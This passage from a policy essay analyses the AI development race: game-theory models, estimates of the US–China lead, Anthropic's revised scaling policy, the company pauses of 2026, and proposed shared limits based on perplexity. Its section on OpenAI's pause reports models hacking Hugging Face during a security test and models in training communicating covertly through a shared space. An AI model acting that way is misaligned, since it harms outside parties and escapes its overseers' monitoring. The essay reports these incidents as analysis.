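Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose five teams have an enmity of 1, μ is 2, and every team has a safety level of 0.4. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. The AI has a 0.4 chance of working, so winning instead of losing is worth 0.4 to the team, and the gain is 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.002. But the team already had a one in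 five chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. This lowers the team's expected payoff by 0.2 × 0.01, also 0.002. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. In general, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

All five teams would be better off if they all took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With these numbers, that payoff is 0.08. If every team chose a safety level of 1, each would still win a fifth of the time, the AI would always work, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.2. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma even though every team fears the disaster.

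The formulas for the other cases give the following chances of disaster, again with μ at 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams generally make the race more dangerous, and so does more hatred of losing. But more teams lower the risk when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

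Knowing more about rivals' capability can lead a team to take fewer precautions, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has to choose a single moderate level of safety, but a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader with a lead of 1 or more chooses complete safety.

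AI companies publish test scores for every new model, so the frontier is closer to the model's public-information case than to its no-information case. This doesn't count against evaluators or inspections, because the danger in the model comes from knowing how capable a rival is, whereas assurance depends on knowing how the rival behaves. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who can confirm that a company has slowed down will usually also learn how capable its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

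Under their formulas, if one of five teams drops out and nothing else changes, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 falls from 60 to 50 per cent where nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67 to 61 per cent where everything is public. The race would continue but be safer, contrary to the claim that stopping alone is futile. The benefit would be smaller if the departing company's researchers and computers went to its rivals, and might vanish if that company had been the most careful of the five. Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that the industry is safer with his company in it.

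The model is simplified in important ways. Its teams cannot talk to each other, make agreements or wait. A team in the model can also be certain of avoiding disaster if it takes every precaution, which nobody building AI today can be.

### The lead over China

The result about leaders resembles Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. In his view, democracies can use that lead to be more careful, and can lengthen it by denying China advanced chips. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, and the one it feared was a neck-and-neck race.

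Estimates of the American lead over China vary with the source and with what is measured. The unconfirmed remarks by DeepSeek's founder put the lead in models at six to 18 months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) gave the United States a lead of a few months in research and development but a multiyear lead in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead was "nowhere near that long".

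Whether Amodei's plan can provide the extra year or two he hopes for depends on where the lead falls in that range. An 18-month lead would cover most of that time, but if the lead is only a few months, the rest would have to come from an understanding with China or from slowing China down.

Spreading the slowdown over a longer period doesn't gain more time if both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to three quarters of China's pace. China catches up after 24 months, during which American companies do 18 months' worth of work. The slowdown has given them six extra months, exactly the length of the lead they have used up.

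Parrack argued for pacing because the United States and China would not advance at the same speed. He estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If that is right, American companies could cut their pace almost in half without losing ground. He added that haste also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

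The advantage in computing power could fail if China pools its computers while American companies keep theirs apart, or if export controls on chips break down. Theft is the more immediate problem. Parrack warned that much of the lead could disappear overnight if Chinese companies can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or copy its abilities by training on its answers. He concluded that American companies should use some of the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

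Copying may also mean that a slowdown among American companies would slow their foreign rivals. *America First*, a Substack essay whose writer admits to speculating, suggests that laboratories outside the United States may depend on the public output of American models. If so, the American lead would last longer than the usual estimates imply. The essay proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Until someone does, the idea is a reason to doubt that China would continue at its present speed, but it is too uncertain to base policy on.

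Lifland accepted that the lead is short but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei treats China's intentions as fixed, while Lifland thinks an American pause might change them. Both allow that China might race anyway, and the public evidence doesn't rule out either view. Eric Xu has said that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they feel the risks, which favours Amodei's view for now.

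### Whether it makes sense to race at all

Racing looks rational in these games partly because of the payoffs assigned to it. Katja Grace, a researcher who has argued for slowing AI down, objects that a racer would also suffer the catastrophe. In an ordinary arms race, the winning country keeps its weapons and its citizens survive. If winning the AI race may kill the winner, racing could be a mistake even for a company acting alone.

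Whether a company should stop when its rival won't depends on how much its racing would add to the danger and how much it minds losing. Suppose, using invented figures, that company B will race whatever happens. If company A stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If A joins in, haste raises it to 30 per cent, but A has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. A's own success is worth 1 to A, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If A thinks B's success would be nine tenths as good as its own, stopping is worth 0.72 and racing 0.665, so A should stop even though B won't. If A thinks B's success would be only half as good, stopping is worth 0.4 and racing 0.525, so A should race. On these figures, A should stop if it values B's success at more than about 78 per cent of its own.

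Grace's objection is strongest for companies whose leaders trust each other. Amodei said at Davos that he was very confident he and Hassabis could work things out, so he should be reluctant to gamble on beating Hassabis. The objection is weaker for governments that regard each other's victory as a disaster.

Executives defend joining the race by arguing that their own company is safer than the rest, so its participation lowers the risk. Amodei has made this argument about Anthropic, and he might be right. But the heads of several companies can all believe this, and only one company can be the safest. If each overestimates how careful he is, they will all join the race to make it safer and together make it more dangerous.

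A chief executive may also give too little weight to a catastrophe even if he estimates its odds correctly. He bears his own share of the harm, and perhaps his family's, while everyone else on earth bears the rest. The possible reward is far more concentrated. A risk that looks worth taking to him can therefore be terrible for the public, so the race may be unreasonable even if every company calculates correctly.

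### Whether one company could move the others

A company that stopped might persuade others to follow. Amodei makes a similar argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top", though he applies it to safety practices and not to stopping. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

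Amodei's examples, such as publishing a safety technique or hiring a team of testers, are easy for a competitor to copy without losing its place at the frontier. A company that gave up the race would lose its place. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, which has more power to get others to raise their standards. If that company stopped, it would lose its lead within months, and others would find its example less attractive as it fell behind. He admits that staying ahead also has a drawback, because it speeds up the whole field.

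Still, a stop by the leader would differ from a stop by a company in fifth place. Rivals speed up partly to catch up, and the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved less safely when they were behind. If the leader paused, the others would have less catching up to do, so they could be more careful, or they could try to take the lead for good. What the next company did would also reveal something about what its head wanted, which a private remark to Russell does not.

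The effect of one company stopping depends largely on whether it stops for good or conditionally. If it announced a two-month pause and promised to extend it for as long as its main rivals joined in, each rival would have a reason to join that a permanent withdrawal would not provide. The company would also learn whether they were in an assurance game, in which each prefers to stop if the others do. If nobody joined, it could resume after losing only two months.

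### Talk of an arms race

In the assurance game, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A chief executive who thinks his rival is 70 per cent likely to stop should stop, but one who thinks the chance is 60 per cent should race. A ten-point drop in that estimate can therefore start a race even if nobody wants one. Politicians and executives who keep saying that the other side will never slow down may be lowering these estimates and helping to cause the race they predict.

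In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also count. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Trying to secure a safe lead could convince China that it has to race harder, which would erase the lead.

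Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that whichever country builds it first will be able to use it. Amodei could answer that a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to learn how to control AI. This argument holds only if the leader spends that time on safety, and a government that believes a small advantage decides everything will be tempted to protect its lead instead.

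Companies can see their rivals' new models and data centres, and they would keep competing for customers even if nobody used the word "race". Acting as if China had no interest in the technology would be dangerous if it did. The evidence from the games supports the critics' narrower point that a country or company harms itself if it describes a real assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma.

Russell calls the contest an arms race and says nobody can leave it on their own, which gives a nervous chief executive another reason to expect his rivals to continue. But he also says that each of those rivals secretly wants to disarm. If they were already in the assurance game and all believed him about one another, this would be the most useful thing anyone could tell them. However, second-hand remarks from people he won't name are unlikely to make any of them 90 per cent sure of the other four.

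## What happened when companies slowed down on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work on their own in 2026, and their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, kept their jobs. The delays were short and affected only part of the work, and nobody has reported a rival joining in. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally earlier that year, in the same month that Russell said no chief executive could disarm "unilaterally".

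### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about how well it must protect its models as they become more capable. The original version grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. In it, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

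By May 2025 Anthropic's rules were more detailed and gave the company more flexibility. If it could not provide the third level of protection for a model that needed it, Amodei and the official in charge of the policy could approve stopgap measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also monitor new models during pretraining, the first stage of training, and pause training if one became as capable as the model it could not yet secure. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

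Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, a week after Russell's interview with AFP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its work in two situations:

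| Policy | Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | It cannot meet the safety procedures for its next models | Pause scaling, delay release, or both |
| May 2025 | A model in training matches one it cannot yet secure | Pause training until the security is in place |
| February 2026 | It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
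| February 2026 | All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| February 2026 | Competitors are close behind and some have weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race as most people see it. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The other condition is also hard to meet, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise. The policy suits the assurance game, in which each company holds back if the others do, but Anthropic would need to be very sure that the others were holding back.

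### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. Its tests were too imprecise to show when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk of someone using them to make a weapon was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Because the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The American government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

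Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the higher levels of protection alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If a protection was out of reach, the promise to pause until it was in place would have required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have meant stopping.

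The main reason the policy document gives is "a collective action problem". If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the result could be "a world that is less safe". GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also treats this as the company's main justification. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

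Within days of Russell stating his fourth proposition, that no company can stop alone, Anthropic wrote the same idea into its rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested publicly that no single company could slow down without regulators. But Anthropic's post gives competition as the reason for the change and does not mention investors. That omission is not strong evidence that investors played no part, since few companies would announce that shareholders had asked for weaker safety rules. According to Slashdot's summary, Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, so the directors did not overrule him.

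Anthropic admitted a weak point in its argument. The situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". In its account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic describes safeguards that it built because of the rules, including filters that block dangerous questions about weapons, but no pause. It had applied the third level of protection on its own in May 2025 "at reasonable costs". The company gave up its promise because of a forecast about its rivals, which may well be right, but which nobody has tested by pausing.

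The old promise was also weaker than it looked. An Anthropic insider, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably. The promise was therefore conditional from the start, and version 3.0 made the condition much clearer. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in July, and has kept the explanation about collective action (Anthropic, 2026).

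The change began to matter in November. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told American regulators it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked the matching protections. The new rule allows it to keep training while it prepares a report for publication and works towards goals such as logging and monitoring all its critical AI development.

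### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short statement against the company. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers cited the February change as an example.

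Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which the company announced with a long explanation and a new document. Whether weakening them was wrong depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have helped, which the statement does not address.

In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including Nobel laureates and winners of the highest prizes in computing and mathematics. The signatories include both Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The two men agree that Anthropic should not present itself as the safe company, but would disagree completely about whether it should stop.

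Russell is not among the first 21 signatories on the statement's website, who include the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich. The list has more than a thousand names, so he may still have signed. He would have had reason to hesitate, since the statement blames one company for behaviour that he attributes to a trap all the companies are caught in.

A web search found no direct reply from Anthropic. In his essay twelve days later, Amodei conceded that the company had "made many mistakes", but thought its record "validates the overall strategy" of staying at the frontier and setting an example. Investors largely ignored the critics. The share offering went ahead the next day, while more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

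### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed down because of two problems with its models, which Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. During a security test in the summer, its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then discovered that models in training had been able to communicate for months through a shared space that worked like a message board.

It is not clear how long OpenAI stopped training. A web search turns up no dates for when it stopped or restarted. Parrack's estimate of weeks to months covers failed training runs and a cancelled release as well as the pause. A reader commenting on Amodei's November essay thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn, but gave no source. Altman has said only that internal development has slowed in recent months. A delay of several weeks is the most the evidence supports, and it may have been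 a series of interruptions rather than one pause.

OpenAI kept releasing models. By 15 September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discussed partly because of concerns that its misbehaviour would be harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The release does not show that training had resumed, because OpenAI may have finished training the model before the trouble began.

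Altman kept his job, so investors will tolerate some delay. But this delay was easy for them to accept, because a company whose models attack outsiders and cheat in training has a faulty product, and it would lose customers and face lawsuits if it carried on. Even Jensen Huang thinks such a company should pause. Russell was talking about a chief executive who stops because AI development itself is too dangerous, and investors would be less tolerant of that.

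The other companies did not wait for OpenAI to recover. Amodei used the Hugging Face incident to argue for slowing the industry, but Anthropic went on to release Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

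He announced other measures in the same essay. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

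The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic gave up some time, some staff and whatever it would have earned from new models, but it kept its existing business. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still use all its current models. Its researchers can also keep working with those models, and nothing in the announcement stops them from improving models that have already been pretrained.

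That last possibility made some people suspicious. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was going to use the time and computing power for their later training anyway. Another noticed that the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress met. A third thought a fake delay would be very risky after such a public announcement, because someone inside the company would expose it.

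Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the delay is real, though Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to. The transfer of staff is some evidence that it is, since a company that only wanted to appear cautious could have announced the delay and left its best engineers where they were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and that at other times "their hands are forced".

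Anthropic's February policy also did not require the delay because, as far as the public record shows, the company had neither a long lead nor evidence that all its competitors were being careful. Anthropic delayed alone nine months after explaining why it could not promise to. Russell's phrase "cannot do so unilaterally" does not distinguish between declining to promise a delay and being unable to delay.

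### How much time the measures gain

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wants a full pause, thought the delay would do very little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reported that the median estimate from the group's model was two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

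The group uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. It works with wide ranges of possible outcomes and reports the middle one, so the true figure could be quite different. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run but continues its research. This explains most of the result, because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and can use them when the run starts. The resulting AI model is late but better than planned, so the company makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thought his group's computer model slightly underestimated the delay.

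He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect because it applies again each time Anthropic trains a better model. If the company kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would come about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

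Both results fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock calculate that even the 60-day wait he wants the law to require would gain only about four months. If Anthropic is the only company that waits, the gain may be even smaller, because a rival could reach the same capabilities first.

Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have described the driver as slowing only to 85.

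The estimates measure only how much extra time society would get to prepare. Amodei said that the pretraining delay was mainly for security and alignment, and six weeks of work by an extra hundred engineers could make the next model harder to steal even if the delay postponed nothing. Lifland also saw value in practising the 14-day wait. But Anthropic's delay is likely to give society only days more to prepare, and the waiting period perhaps a month.

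### What investors did

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, although they should have fallen if investors punish any chief executive who slows down. Nolan reported a jump of roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cited a Reuters figure of about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading. An increase of that size added about $130 billion to the company's value.

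The shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, then fallen below the $83 offer price the following week. The 8 per cent rise to $98.85 after Amodei published his essay implies that they had already climbed back to about $91.50, so the announcement did not cause most of the recovery from that low.

The price may also have risen because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful, or expected the regulations Amodei was asking for to favour large companies. The opening price also reflects only the first reaction to an essay of more than 4,000 words.

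The rise therefore does not show that investors reward caution, but it makes it hard to argue that they punish every delay. None of these explanations would matter much if shareholders had regarded six weeks as a disaster. Amodei was also in a strong position when he made the announcement, because the share sale 11 days earlier had raised about $81 billion. Investors who disliked the delay could sell their shares but could not get their money back from Anthropic.

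### Whether anyone followed

The day after the announcement, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wondered whether any rival would follow. By 5 December, nobody had reported another company delaying a training run or holding back a model in response. Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but proposing what companies should agree to do is different from following Anthropic's example. OpenAI's slower months came earlier and had a separate cause.

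Five days is too short to judge whether other companies will copy Anthropic. A company that wanted to would have to change its plans and move staff, and it might not announce the decision right away. Rivals could also adopt most of Anthropic's measures without falling behind, so if Amodei is right that good practices spread, the 14-day wait is a likely candidate.

People inside the companies expected slowing down alone to be difficult. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it, but did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

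The signatories know that pressure more directly than Russell does, and their wording is close to his. Yet two of the companies did slow down for a few weeks under it, and neither chief executive was dismissed, so Russell's claim is too strong if it covers delays of that length. The cases are much weaker evidence about stopping, because both companies kept selling their models and doing research, and both expected to train the next one. They also give no sign that the other companies would stop if one did, since Anthropic carried on while OpenAI was in trouble and no company is known to have waited for Anthropic. Amodei will face a harder test in January if he is dissatisfied with the new model's security. Each further month of delay would use up more of Anthropic's lead, and shareholders who bought in November would learn how cautious the company is.

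## Whether rival companies could agree to slow down

Rival AI companies could each slow down on matching terms, but a binding agreement between them might break American antitrust law, which protects competition. Russell argues that governments must act because no company can stop alone, but he does not consider a deal among the companies themselves. For such a deal, the companies would need a shared measure of progress, a trigger for slowing down, a way to verify compliance, a penalty for cheating, and legal permission. By December 2026, two of them had begun to give outside evaluators access, but they disagreed about the measure, and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits included no penalty.

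### What companies and their staff proposed

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement that ended with a conditional offer. If there were ways to verify what competitors were doing, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare). Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

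"We expect" is weaker than "we will", but a pause in exchange for a pause is close to what Russell says the executives want.

On 28 July, staff from several competing companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Counts of the signatories vary by source and probably by date. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1,134. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the figure in its title a day after the letter appeared, and the letter's own total is 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

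The signatories asked for the American government's help developing ways to pace automated AI research, not for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. Signing also committed only the signatories, not their employers. Seven weeks after Zhao signed, his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown.

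OpenAI made the third proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman wrote that AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

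OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. The same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The company would accept a limit that might one day stop it, but it does not wish to stop now.

### A shared measure

Companies cannot agree on a limit without a numerical measure of their models' capability. Pachocki suggested using perplexity a week before Altman and Brockman's post. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

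Suppose a model predicts the next four words of a text, one at a time, and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4, so the model typically gave the right word a one in four chance. Perplexity is the inverse of that typical probability. Here it is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

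Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Since a lower loss means better predictions, companies would set a limit by promising not to train a model with a loss below, say, 0.89 until they could monitor such a model properly.

The idea has advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many standard tests of AI have become obsolete. Loss may also be a better measure than computing power. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Much of the progress came from better methods, which a limit on computing power would not have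 restricted.

OpenAI also gave up some secrecy to make the proposal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and offered to collaborate on them, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

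Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and this can make it much more capable while leaving the pretraining loss where it was. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests:

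| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

With a floor of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 is the more capable of the two.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily game the measure. In *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises him as saying that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. The company would then escape the limit while giving up almost nothing.

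Finally, he thought a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous even while slowing its development.

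The companies would also have trouble comparing their models' losses, because each measures loss on its own texts and in its own units. Kaplan warned that readers could therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's measure might be 0.95 or 0.80 on Anthropic's. The companies would need a common test text, and an outsider would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

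In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. He found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did among the most capable downloadable models (52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most make a year's progress take about two years. Ivanov is not confident that it does. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, which would reduce the slowdown. But even half of that slowdown would gain much more time than the six weeks for which Anthropic delayed its next model.

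Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two are closer than some headlines suggest. Capability scores have faults too, because a company can prepare its models for the tests, or deliberately not prepare them to stay under a limit.

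### A trigger

The idea of a pause that starts when a model fails a test goes back to the autumn of 2023, when researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then in Oxford, proposed one for the leading companies. The open letter of that March had asked everyone to pause on the same day for six months. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, wanted companies to pause only after somebody discovered a sufficiently dangerous capability, and to do so each time it happened. Their scheme has five steps:

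1. Developers or outsiders test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays planned training runs for similar models, and withholds them from release. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and publishes no related research.
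3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The news could come from the developer, from a public announcement or from a "mutual auditor", a single organisation that tests several companies' models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

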